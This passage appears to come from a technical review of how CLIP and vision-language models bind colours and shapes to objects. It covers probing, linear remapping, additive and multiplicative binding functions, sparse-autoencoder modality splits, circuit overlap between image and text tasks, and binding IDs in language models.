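The term $d\cdot\bar C$ measures how much closer one image is than the other to the content that the captions share, which is unrelated to who surrounds whom. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, checked five CLIP and SigLIP models for this effect. In 60% to 64% of the examples that failed the image test, $d\cdot e$ was positive, as it should be, but smaller than this irrelevant term. When they removed the captions' shared direction from the image vectors, the group score of CLIP ViT-B/32 rose from 9% to 31%, equal to its text score. A group score of 8% or 9% therefore makes CLIP look worse than it is. But the text score of 31% is only six points above guessing, and no correction of this kind can raise it.

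### Each vector records the pairing on its own

If $d\cdot e$ is too small, one of the encoders may have lost the pairing, or both may have kept it but recorded it in unrelated directions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, by Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, presents evidence for the second explanation.

In tests on computer-generated scenes with two objects, CLIP ViT-L/14 had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped. It scored 58% on simple 3D shapes (the CLEVR dataset) and 50% on animals in unnatural colours (PUG:SPARE). A linear probe was then trained for each kind of object, such as one that predicts the colour of the cube from the image vector. On combinations of two objects absent from the training data, these image probes were right 96% of the time for shapes and 95% for animals. Text probes, which use caption vectors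 instead, reached 100% on both.

Guessing among eight colours gives 12% accuracy, but this baseline is too low. A probe that can detect only which two colours are in the scene, not which object has which, will be right at least half the time. To get a better baseline, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to list the colours in a scene without tying them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images of shapes and 85% for captions. Probes on CLIP's vectors still score clearly higher, though by a smaller margin than over guessing.

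The result also depends on the scenes being simple. With ten shapes in a scene, image probes fell to around 60%, while text probes stayed above 80%. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that a linear probe got almost no binding information from DINOv2's summary token when scenes held 18 objects.

The evidence from natural photographs is less certain. Anudeep and Poddar trained a small network to tell right captions from wrong ones using CLIP's image and caption vectors together. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of photographs with plausible wrong captions, it scored between 50% and 51.5% when the wrong caption swapped two objects or two attributes. The network probably failed to learn the task, so these scores reveal little about what the vectors contain and are only weak evidence against Koishigarina and colleagues. It had only a few hundred photographs per category to learn from. It also scored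 50% when the wrong caption replaced one attribute with another, which requires no binding, whereas CLIP's ordinary matching score gets about 80% on SugarCrepe's replacement categories.

For simple scenes, both encoders record which object has which colour, but in different ways. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of the image probes with those of the text probes and found a cosine similarity of 0.20 for shapes and 0.09 for animals. CLIP's two encoders represent "red" and "cube" similarly enough to match each concept between an image and a caption, but they differ in how they represent that the cube is the red one.

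### How far a linear map repairs the match

If the two encoders record the pairing in different directions, rotating or stretching one encoder's vectors may be enough to correct the mismatch. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its text vectors by a learned matrix $A$, making the score $f(x)\cdot A\,g(y)$. They trained $A$ with a contrastive loss and added captions with swapped pairings to each batch, which created an incentive to match pairings correctly that ordinary training lacks. For comparison, they also reported results for versions of CLIP in which training with such captions had updated all the weights.

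| Test | CLIP | With linear map | All weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, colours swapped | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| Animals, colours swapped | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| ARO photographs, attributes swapped | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| SugarCrepe photographs, words swapped | 62% | 74% | 75% |
| ImageNet, naming one object | 56% | 46% | 53% |

The first two rows are for CLIP ViT-L/14, where the matrix has about 590,000 numbers and the full model has 428 million. The other rows are for the smaller ViT-B/32, with a matrix trained on captions from COCO, a photograph dataset. Random guessing would score 50% in the first four rows.

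On the generated scenes, the new matrix fixes the problem almost completely, which is good evidence that the information was already there. On photographs it closes only part of the gap to a perfect score, but updating every weight did little better. The last row shows that the new matrix also made CLIP ten points worse at naming single objects, or five points worse when Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on a different set of captions.

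More seriously, the repair fails on coloured objects that were absent from training. In the scenes above, every coloured object in the tests, such as a brown cube, had also appeared in training, though alongside a different object. On a version of the shapes task that kept some coloured objects out of training, the linear map scored 1.29%. After Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the same data so that training included every coloured object, it scored 94.3%. With all of its weights updated, CLIP still scored only 0.25% on the unseen objects. The linear map seems to have learned how to translate particular coloured objects from one encoder's code to the other's, without learning a general rule for combining a colour with a shape.

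### A scene vector as a sum of objects

The same three researchers looked for the reason in a follow-up. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, begin by separating two abilities. In their terms, a "concept" is a single feature value such as red or square, and an object is a combination of them. A model has concept recognition if, for any scene, every feature in it gets a higher matching score than every feature that is absent. It has object recognition if the same holds for whole objects:

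$$\min_{o\,\in\,\text{scene}} s(x,o) \;>\; \max_{o'\,\notin\,\text{scene}} s(x,o')$$

For an image of a red square and a blue circle, concept recognition requires "red" and "blue" to score above "green". Object recognition requires "red square" and "blue circle" to score above "blue square". A model binds if it can do both. Each encoder has a binding function, which maps the list of objects in a scene to the encoder's vector for that scene. To match captions correctly, the image and text encoders need compatible binding functions.

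Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's binding function starts with something close to addition. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the vectors of all the scenes that contain it, then approximated each two-object scene by adding the vectors of its two objects. With CLIP ViT-B/32, the share of the variation between scene vectors that these sums reproduced ($R^2$) was 0.90 for captions and 0.75 for images of animals. It rose to 0.92 and 0.84 when the averages also took account of each object's position. Untrained networks of the same design reached at most 0.69 for captions and 0.53 for images, so training accounts for much of the structure but not all of it.

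They could also edit a scene by arithmetic. To turn a red cube next to a blue sphere into a green cube next to a blue sphere, they computed

$$\tilde z = f(x) - u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{green cube}}$$

and looked for the real scene whose vector was closest to $\tilde z$. On CLEVR this was the intended scene essentially every time, as long as the two objects had no feature in common. When they did, as with a red cube and a red sphere, the success rate fell to 38%, and for the larger ViT-L/14 it fell from 98% to 10%. The object vectors are therefore less separable than the $R^2$ figures suggest.

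### Why binding needs an interaction term

A sum of objects can preserve the pairing only if an object's vector is more than the sum of its features. Suppose that it isn't, and that every object vector is a colour vector plus a shape vector, $u(c,s) = a_c + b_s$. Then, as with any list of features, the red square and blue circle add up to the same vector as the blue square and red circle. Giving colour more weight or adding dimensions changes nothing, because every term that depends on colour alone or on shape alone appears in both sums. Now add an interaction term $m(c,s)$ that depends on the combination. The difference between the two scene vectors becomes

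$$m(\text{red},\text{square}) + m(\text{blue},\text{circle}) - m(\text{blue},\text{square}) - m(\text{red},\text{circle})$$

Binding is possible only if this isn't zero. One simple choice is to multiply a number for the colour by a number for the shape, $m(c,s) = p_c\,q_s$. The difference then factors into

$$(p_{\text{red}} - p_{\text{blue}})(q_{\text{square}} - q_{\text{circle}})$$

which is nonzero whenever the colours have different numbers and the shapes do too. With red = 1, blue = −1, square = 1 and circle = −1, the red square and the blue circle each contribute 1, for a total of 2. The blue square and the red circle each contribute −1, for a total of −2. A single extra number is enough to tell the two scenes apart.

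CLIP does have an interaction term. Uselis and colleagues removed the additive part of each image vector by subtracting the average vectors for its individual colours and animals. The accuracy of probes for single features then fell from 94% to 5%, but the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. This result is complicated a little by the untrained network, where object probes already reached 71% on the image vectors. Almost any nonlinear network will mix features to some extent, and a probe can pick up on this mixing.

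However, an interaction term doesn't guarantee a usable rule. An encoder could store an arbitrary vector for every combination of colour and shape in a lookup table. The table would work for the objects it contains, and any probe trained on them would succeed. But if brown cubes were missing from the table, the encoder couldn't work out their entry from other brown things and other cubes, and nothing would make two encoders with separately built tables fill in the new entry the same way.

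To see which kind of rule CLIP uses, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict its scene vectors from a list of each object's features. They tested them only on scenes made of objects left out of training. A simple rule should be easy to learn from the training objects and should also work for the new ones. In the best case, the predicted vectors for images supported concept recognition 97% of the time but object recognition only 17% of the time. The figures were 100% and 21% for captions, and 100% and 10% for images in DINOv2. Two methods based on decision trees and a formula with a built-in product did no better.

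This fits well with the linear map's collapse on unseen objects. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge, though, that "complex" here only means hard for the predictors they tried. The image datasets also contain few distinct objects, 24 for the shapes and 96 for the animals, so there is little data from which to infer a rule. And a table-like code doesn't by itself explain why CLIP fails on combinations as familiar as a red cube. The missing incentive in contrastive training still explains those failures better.

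### Models that learn to bind

Uselis and colleagues then asked whether a model with CLIP's design could learn a simple rule under better conditions. They trained pairs of transformers from scratch, with about 20 million parameters each, using a contrastive loss. In the main experiments, each scene was a list of tokens giving the features of one or two objects, not a picture, and each query named either one feature or one object. Every object in the test scenes was new to the model.

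Concept recognition carried over to new objects early, while object recognition took more data and then improved sharply. With 400 possible objects, training had to include about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, object recognition rose from below chance when training covered 30% of the objects to nearly perfect at 40%. As the number of possible objects grew, the share required in training fell, but the number required rose from about 200 to tens of thousands.

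The models that succeeded had learned something close to multiplication. Small networks could now predict their scene vectors for new objects, and the formula that worked best was

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} u_{k,c_{ik}} \;+\; \prod_{i=1}^{2}\prod_{k=1}^{2} v_{i,k,c_{ik}}$$

where $c_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ (say, colour or shape) for object $i$, and the product multiplies the vectors number by number. The sum on the left is the bag of features. The product on the right records the pairing, but only because each $v$ also depends on whether the object comes first or second. Without that index, the same four vectors would be multiplied for both pairings, and the result would again be identical. Across about 500 models, those that recognised new objects best were also those whose vectors this formula predicted best.

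Uselis and colleagues repeated the experiment on images of coloured squares with coloured borders, including noisy and overlapping ones. The successful models again had simple, multiplicative rules.

### Whether the limit is fundamental

In these models, recognising features and recognising objects are not at odds. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) present a proof in *Is CLIP ideal?* that a space in which unit vectors are compared by cosine cannot both represent basic image content and bind attributes to objects. They argue that the vector for a scene with two objects should be close to both objects' vectors and far from all others, so the best choice is the normalised sum of the two. A red car should also be more similar to a black car than to a ball, so colour can shift an object's vector only slightly. For a red object, the shift should point toward the vector for the word "red". If "red"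 shifts cars and balls by the same amount in the same direction, the sum is the same whether the car or the ball is red.

The last step assumes what is in dispute by making the shift identical for every object. That rules out an interaction term, which the requirements that Kang and colleagues start from allow. They show that the result still holds when the shift is randomly disturbed, but an interaction term such as the product of colour and shape is systematic. It can be small enough to keep red cars close to black cars and still separate the two scenes. The proof is better read as an explanation of why purely additive vectors fail.

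There may still be a trade-off in practice, because the linear map improved binding but made CLIP worse at naming single objects. The loss was ten points with one set of training captions, five with another, and only three when training updated all the weights, so it looks more like a side effect of the method than an unavoidable result of better binding.

It is less clear how far the results from the controlled models apply to CLIP. They show that a model with two separate encoders and a cosine score can bind features in principle. But the objects had only two or three clearly defined features, and each scene held at most two objects. Training also included queries about single objects and wrong answers made by swapping features, both of which are rare in web captions. Uselis and colleagues attribute the success to coverage, but without the swapped answers, training might have encouraged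 binding as little as CLIP's does. They also point out that no real-world dataset has the complete set of combinations needed to repeat the test.

Some evidence from real models supports this. ColorSwap is a benchmark like Winoground in which the two captions differ in which object has which colour. Guessing would pass its text test on 25% of examples. Anudeep and Poddar found that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 passes on 35.7%, while a model of the same design trained on the public LAION dataset passes on 56.3%. Because the two models share a design, the gap of about 20 points must come from the data or the details of training. The largest SigLIP model they tested reached 67.3%, while OpenAI's own larger CLIP reached 32.7%.

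Other approaches give up the single vector. Kang and colleagues kept all of CLIP's patch and word vectors, computed the similarity of every patch to every word, and trained a small network to score the resulting grid. This raised accuracy on ARO's attribute swaps from 61.8% to 68.1%, about as much as the linear map did. In Anudeep and Poddar's experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model receives CLIP's patch tokens, scored 46.8% on Winoground's text test, compared with 28.3% for the matching score of its encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14.

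## Whether images and text use the same internal features and circuits

CLIP's image and text encoders represent single concepts similarly enough to match a picture with its caption, but they represent pairings of colour and shape differently. A VLM might represent images and text more similarly, because a single network processes the text together with the image encoder's output. That network could use the same feature for red in a picture and in a sentence, and the same circuit to answer questions about either. Either kind of sharing would be evidence of a merged representation, but not proof.

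### The case for shared concepts

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes single units in CLIP that respond to one concept in several forms. One unit responded to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, and a picture of the word "spider". These units were all in CLIP's image encoder, which received the word as pixels. They show that the image encoder links pictures of a concept with pictures of related words, but they don't show that CLIP uses the same features for images and typed text.

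A stronger hint came in 2024 from Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE on Claude's activations for text alone and found features that also responded to images, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Because the SAE was not trained on image activations, Claude itself must have used similar directions for the bridge in text and images. Nearly all the later evidence comes from much smaller open models.

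Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that this kind of sharing is general. They took the name from a theory in neuroscience, which holds that a hub in the anterior temporal lobe combines information from regions devoted to single senses. In a language model, the early layers would map every kind of input into a common space, the middle layers would compute there, and the last layers would turn the result into output. If $h$ is the model's activation at some layer, an image should then be closer to its own caption than to another one:

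$$\text{sim}\big(h(\text{image}), h(\text{its caption})\big) > \text{sim}\big(h(\text{image}), h(\text{another caption})\big)$$

On 1,000 photographs from COCO, this held on average for LLaVA-7B and for Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta. Neither model's training explicitly rewards similarity between images and captions, but LLaVA uses CLIP as its image encoder, and CLIP's training did. Chameleon therefore gives clearer evidence that this can happen without such a reward.

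An image's representation can easily be closer to its own caption than to other captions, even if it is far from all of them. Capturing which objects are in the picture would be enough. Wu and colleagues ran a stricter test on sentences and formal descriptions of their meaning. They swapped the two names in the description of "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", which kept the same words but made Evelyn the seller. Most of the language models still represented the sentence as closer to the correct description. For images, the comparison captions came from other photographs, so the test couldn't show whether images and captions share only concepts or also the way those concepts are paired.

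Wu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an intermediate activation to find the word it most resembles. They gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. In some middle layers, the closest word in the whole vocabulary was the name of the image's colour for more than 20% of the patch tokens.

Wu and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from an intervention on Chameleon. They showed the model an image with two colours and overwrote the activations for one of them with the text-derived vector for a third colour minus the one for the old colour. Then they asked the model to name both colours. They report that the edits reliably changed the answer as intended, whereas a general bias toward saying the inserted word would have affected both colours in the answer. A vector from text could therefore stand in for a colour at a particular place in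 an image.

A similar intervention failed in LLaVA-NeXT 7B when the steering vectors came from text. Rajaram and colleagues first averaged the model's activations over pictures of one kind of object, did the same for another kind, and added the difference to the image tokens of a new picture. These vectors worked well. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm toward "pizza", for example, the model described an outdoor picnic. But vectors computed from the names of the objects did no better than random ones.

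The models' training may explain the difference. Chameleon was trained on images and text together from the start, while LLaVA-NeXT was built by attaching a CLIP encoder to an existing language model. The edits also differed. Wu and colleagues overwrote activations from one layer onward and changed only plain colours, whereas Rajaram and colleagues added a vector at a single layer and tried to change what the object was.

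### Different directions for the same concept

Image vectors and text vectors usually occupy separate regions of the space they share, a separation researchers call the modality gap. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work reporting that the gap exists before training begins and persists because images contain more detail than their captions.

Images and text can represent concepts in the same way even when there is a gap between their vectors. Suppose every image vector had the same vector added to it. The images would then lie far from the text, but the step from "cat" to "dog" would point in the same direction for both, and subtracting the added vector would close the gap.

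SAEs suggest that the concepts differ as well. When researchers train one SAE on image and text vectors together, it often learns one feature for dogs in pictures and another for dogs in captions. This is known as a modality split. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, looked for its cause in CLIP and three similar models, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. They assume that an image vector $x$ and its caption's vector $y$ contain the same concepts at the same strengths $z_i$, but possibly in different directions:

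$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

To estimate the directions, they trained one SAE on images from COCO and another on the captions. They looked for image and text features that tended to be active for the same image–caption pairs, then measured the cosine distance between those features (one minus the cosine), which is 0 for identical directions and about 1 for unrelated ones. Features that were active together more consistently pointed in more similar directions, but even when the correlation was 0.8 or higher, the distances centred on a value above zero.

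Features can be active together without meaning the same thing, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with 65 human-labelled object categories. For each category, they picked the feature in each SAE that best distinguished examples containing the object from the rest. The mean cosine distance between the image feature and the text feature was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees, so the directions are related but far from identical. Training SAEs separately can cause some differences, but it can't explain the whole distance, because features from two image SAEs, or from two text SAEs, were closer to each other than image features were to text features.

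These different directions would explain the modality split. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the image and text directions for "dog", a shared SAE can give each its own feature and reconstruct both exactly. Or it can use a single feature halfway between them, which loses part of each. With $\rho = \phi\cdot\psi$, the share of the squared length that it loses is

$$1 - \left(\phi\cdot\frac{\phi+\psi}{\lVert\phi+\psi\rVert}\right)^2 = 1 - \frac{1+\rho}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

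At a cosine of 0.489, this is about 26%. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so an SAE with enough features will split the concept. If it has too few, it will tend to merge directions that are close together, whether or not they represent the same concept.

Some researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a penalty that encourages images and text to activate the same features. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a single concept and two such penalties, the best SAE keeps the two exact features until the penalty reaches a certain strength, then abruptly replaces them with the compromise. The features then look shared even though the directions in the model haven't changed.

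Lee and colleagues instead train separate SAEs and then match their features, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They tested this on CLIP ViT-B/32 by comparing an image's feature strengths with those of many captions. With matching, a correct caption ranked first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a shared SAE and 0.0% for the separate SAEs before matching. The matching only recorded which image feature corresponds to which text feature, without changing any directions. CLIP's encoders therefore seem to share many concepts but represent them differently.

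### How much of the split comes from the tool

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found a much weaker split with a different kind of SAE. A standard SAE computes the strengths of all its features at once. The new one uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing, to find the feature that best fits the vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on what remains.

The paper scores each feature by its average strength on images divided by the sum of its average strengths on images and on text. A score of 1 means only images activate the feature, and 0 means only text does. On CLIP's vectors for COCO images and captions, most features of standard SAEs scored near 0 or 1, while many features of the matching-pursuit SAE scored in between. SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 gave similar results. The researchers suggest that the matching-pursuit SAE's early steps remove whatever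 is specific to images or to text, so that later steps can find the shared content.

A middling score shows that both inputs activate a feature, but not that it has the same meaning in both. A feature that responded to dogs in photographs and trains in captions could score 0.5 too. But suppose that the features do match in meaning. The result is then compatible with the 61-degree angle, because two directions that far apart have a large part in common:

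$$\phi \approx 0.86\,s + 0.51\,a, \qquad \psi \approx 0.86\,s - 0.51\,a$$

Here $s$ points halfway between the two directions and $a$ is at right angles to it. One SAE might have $\phi$ and $\psi$ as two separate features, while another might use $s$ as a shared feature and account for the rest in later steps. Because both describe the same activations, the choice of SAE can change how many concepts count as shared without making the model's representations of "dog" in pictures and in text any more similar.

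Results from SAEs trained inside VLMs also depend partly on how the SAE is trained. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) kept Qwen2.5-VL-7B fixed and changed only the SAE's training. They grouped nearby patches with related content and added a penalty that pushed each group toward the same features. At layer 5, the share of features with matching explanations for images and text rose by 4.3%. Language models wrote and compared the explanations, so this figure also depends on how reliably they did so.

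In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found that similar features became active in LLaVA-1.5 when they asked it "What is a clock?" and when they showed it a picture of one. But for the picture, they read the features from the model's written description, so the overlap shows little about the image tokens.

Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs at five depths of LLaVA-NeXT, from layer 8 to layer 24, and asked people to describe what activated each feature in images and in text. The two descriptions matched more often in deeper layers. The same trend appeared in the model's individual neurons, so the SAEs can't have created it. SAEs also can't explain why steering with text vectors failed in the same model, since that experiment didn't use one. The difference between image and text representations is therefore real,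 though how large it looks depends on the tool.

### Separate circuits for the same task

Even if two inputs shared all their features, different parts of the network could process them. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested for this in three VLMs: Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They wrote five tasks that each came in an image version and a text version:

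- count the objects of one kind in a picture or in a list of words
- solve a piece of arithmetic that appears in an image or as typed text
- name the colour of an object from its position in a scene
- recall a fact about a person or landmark, given a photograph or a name
- decide whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

They divided every prompt into the data (the image, or the text that replaces it), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. They defined a component as an attention head or a single neuron at a particular position. They scored each component by activation patching between prompts with different answers, using a gradient-based approximation to save time.

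They then built each circuit from the highest-scoring components and replaced the remaining components' activations with those from the other prompt. They kept the smallest circuit that recovered over 80% of the full model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. On average, this took 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which have more tokens.

To compare an image circuit $A$ with a text circuit $B$, they divided the number of components in both by the number in either:

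$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They rescaled the result so that 0 is the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes and 1 means that the circuits are identical. The models shared only 18% of their components on average, with large differences between the parts of the prompt:

| Part of the prompt | Overlap | After swapping components between circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | No better than random components |
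| Question | 12% | Works nearly as well |
| Answer | 38% | Works nearly as well |

A difference in size between two circuits also lowers their overlap score. If a circuit of 7 components lay entirely inside one of 15, the overlap before rescaling would still be only 47%. The near-zero result for the data is harder to dismiss, because there Nikankin and colleagues ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons the circuits used. Training on images and text from the start doesn't seem to prevent the separation, since Gemma-3's language model learned from images during its original training and still had largely separate circuits.

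The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between the text and image circuits for the same task. For counting bananas in a list of words, for example, they kept the text circuit's components for the list and the answer but replaced its question components with those that had mattered for pictures. The circuit still worked, and so did the reverse swap. Swapping the answer components also worked, but swapping the components that process the list or picture reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components. So the models process the question in a similar way for both inputs, even though the most important components for images and for text are mostly different.

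The components may still receive different content for images and text. The swap changed which components stayed active, but in the bananas example their activations still came from the list of words. A test for a merged representation would have to move the activations themselves, for instance by inserting the model's representation of the bananas from a picture into the run on the list.

### Whether images become text-like too late

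The three VLMs were usually more accurate on the text version of a task. To find out why, Nikankin and colleagues compared each image token with the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer. The similarity rose slowly with depth and became high only after the model had moved the information from the image to later tokens. They suspected that the image tokens took on a useful form too late for the later tokens to use it.

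To test this, they used a method called back-patching. They ran the model on an image prompt and saved the image tokens' activations from a layer in the second half of the network. Then they ran the same prompt again and inserted these activations at a layer in the first half. This let the question tokens attend to a more fully processed version of the image with many layers left to use it.

Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gains varied widely, from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on recalling facts to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging sentiment. Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, which makes a positive result more likely. Back-patching also gives the tokens extra processing, which alone could help, so they back-patched text prompts too and found smaller gains in about 79% of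 cases. This supports their explanation, though text prompts gained at least as much in the rest.

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that image and text representations align only in later layers. At the first layer, a text token represents little more than a word on its own, while an image token has already passed through a whole image encoder. Comparing the two at the same layer will therefore make them look different, even if the image token resembles a word that the model has interpreted in context.

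Krojer and colleagues ran about 3 million image captions through the language model of a vision-language model (VLM) and stored the activations from several layers. For each image token, they looked up the closest stored text activations from any layer. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the image. Across 15 VLMs, 68% of image tokens had at least one fitting word, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Image tokens in the earliest layers were most similar to text from the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 16. In nine of the models, the researchers had trained only the projector between the image encoder and the language model. Some of these nine used a DINOv2 encoder, which had never learned from text. An ordinary language model can therefore take in image tokens in a form close to the one it already uses for words in context.

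This is a generous test, since only one of the five words had to fit, and that word could refer to something elsewhere in the image. An image token can also be closer to "clock" than to any other word and still lie well outside the region that text occupies. GPT-5 received only single words, so the 68% doesn't show whether a token for a gold clock connects the gold to the clock.

Back-patching is still informative, because image tokens may have a recognisable meaning from the start and only later reach the form that the model uses best. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that, in a model that puts image tokens into the text sequence, image and text tokens occupied separate narrow regions in the middle layers and merged by the last layers. They stayed separate in two designs that add the visual information layer by layer. These results come from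 projecting the activations onto three dimensions, which could hide differences in the other dimensions.

If the image tokens merge with text only near the end of the model, the merging may have little effect on the answer. When Rajaram and colleagues set all of LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens to zero in its early layers, its descriptions became incoherent. After layer 12 of 32, doing so made almost no difference. They measured only coherence, and a coherent description can still be wrong. But steering the image tokens also had less effect in later layers, which suggests that most of the image information needed for the answer had already moved to the question and answer tokens.

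Shanbhag and colleagues report a related result for PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. Copying image activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 left the output almost unchanged, whereas doing the same with text activations changed it enormously. They conclude that image tokens barely change as they pass through the model. But the patch would also have little effect if the last layers no longer use the image tokens. This explanation fits better with their finding that patching into the middle layers had a larger effect.

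### When text changes the image tokens

In most of these experiments the image came before the question, so the image tokens had no access to the words. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question before the image and checked whether it changed the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B.

Their images contained two or three coloured shapes. Some questions asked how many shapes were red, some whether there was a circle, and some what lay above the green square. For each object, they trained a linear probe to predict from its image tokens whether the question was about it. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when the text before the image was empty, described objects that weren't there, or described all the objects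 without asking anything, so mentioning an object was not enough to mark its image tokens in a way the probe could detect.

Song and colleagues tested whether the model uses this mark by showing it the same image after two different questions and measuring how an object's tokens changed when the question was about that object. They averaged these changes over many images into a single vector. If the model is asked how many green shapes are in an image that has one, adding the vector to a blue cross's tokens should make it answer "two". These edits changed the answer as intended about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks, while random vectors of the same length did consistently worse.

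A vector from one task usually worked in the others, although the one from the spatial task transferred poorly to counting. Vectors from the coloured shapes also worked on photographs. The mark therefore seems to be largely independent of the object and its features, and to mean something like "this one". It separates relevant objects from irrelevant ones but doesn't tell two relevant objects apart, so it isn't a full binding tag.

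In later layers, the question also changed how strongly the image tokens represented an object's features. Song and colleagues estimated a direction for each colour and shape from images without any text. When the prompt told Qwen to focus on shape, the tokens moved further along the direction for the object's shape and hardly at all along its colour direction. A prompt about colour had the opposite effect. Spatial questions strengthened the representation of both the colour and the shape of the relevant object, several layers after the probe could first detect the mark. The model seems to pick out the object before strengthening its features.

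Song and colleagues then froze the relevant object's tokens from a given layer onward. This reduced the model's preference for that object's colour over the other object's, even when they froze only the last few layers. The late image tokens therefore still mattered, unlike in LLaVA-NeXT. Rajaram and colleagues used a different model and measured coherence, whereas Song and colleagues' measure can detect a small drop in confidence that doesn't change any answers. Freezing also stops all other updates to those tokens, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the strengthened features.

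### Early, middle and late layers

The evidence suggests that models represent images and text separately in the early layers. Image tokens already resemble words in context there, but the models process them with different components from those they use for text. In LLaVA-NeXT, vectors made from words also couldn't steer the image tokens in these layers. Chameleon is the main exception, at least for plain colours. The methods behind these findings all compare the content of the two representations, so they could easily miss a tag that links an object in the image to the words about it.

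The middle layers come closest to the semantic hub. There, information from the image reaches the question tokens well before the model answers, and components chosen for images and for text can replace each other at those tokens. This favours partial merging over loose coupling. But images and text may share only a set of concepts and a way of answering questions, not a record of which object has which features.

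Activations for images and text are most similar in the late layers, but this is weaker evidence of merging than it seems. If the correct answer is "red" for both an image and a text description, the activations at the last token have to become similar to produce that word, even if the model kept the two inputs completely separate until then. The image tokens also become more like text in these layers, but the answer seems to depend on them less by then. A merged representation of an object would have to form earlier, while the model is still grouping features by object.

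## How a language model links an object in an image to words about it

A vision-language model could link an object in an image to the words about it by adding the same tag to the tokens of both, even if the tokens' contents never became similar. To test for such tags, researchers swap the tags of two objects and check whether the model mixes up the facts about them. This method comes from work on text-only models.

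### Binding IDs in text-only models

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, short passages in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Then they asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the activations at each name and each country are the sum of two vectors:

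$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

Here $E_k$ is the $k$-th name and $A_k$ is the country paired with it. The vectors $f_E$ and $f_A$ carry the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand". The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are tags that depend only on the pair's index $k$, and together they form its binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

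Researchers cannot observe a tag on its own, but they can easily estimate the difference between two tags. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second name over many passages and subtracted the average for the first name, so that the contents cancelled out. Adding this difference to the activations at the first name and subtracting it from those at the second swaps the names' tags. When they did this, LLaMA-30B gave Bob's city for Alice and Alice's for Bob, and its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 1%. Swapping the countries' tags instead had nearly the same effect. Swapping the tags of both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

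The tags also carried over between tasks. On a task with three people and three countries, LLaMA-30B scored 88% using tags estimated from the same task, 71% using tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 30%, about chance, without tags. In the smaller LLaMA-13B, accuracy fell to chance when two pairs had tags close together, so the tags have to differ enough for the model to tell them apart.

Language models don't always bind this way. In a multiple-choice task, Feng and Steinhardt found that another model, Tulu-13B, stored an answer's letter and its text together in the same activations, which they call direct binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that order tags work well near the beginning and end of a list but become less precise in the middle. There the models rely more on two other mechanisms, one that finds the answer through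 the word paired with it and one that points directly to the answer.

### The Shapes task

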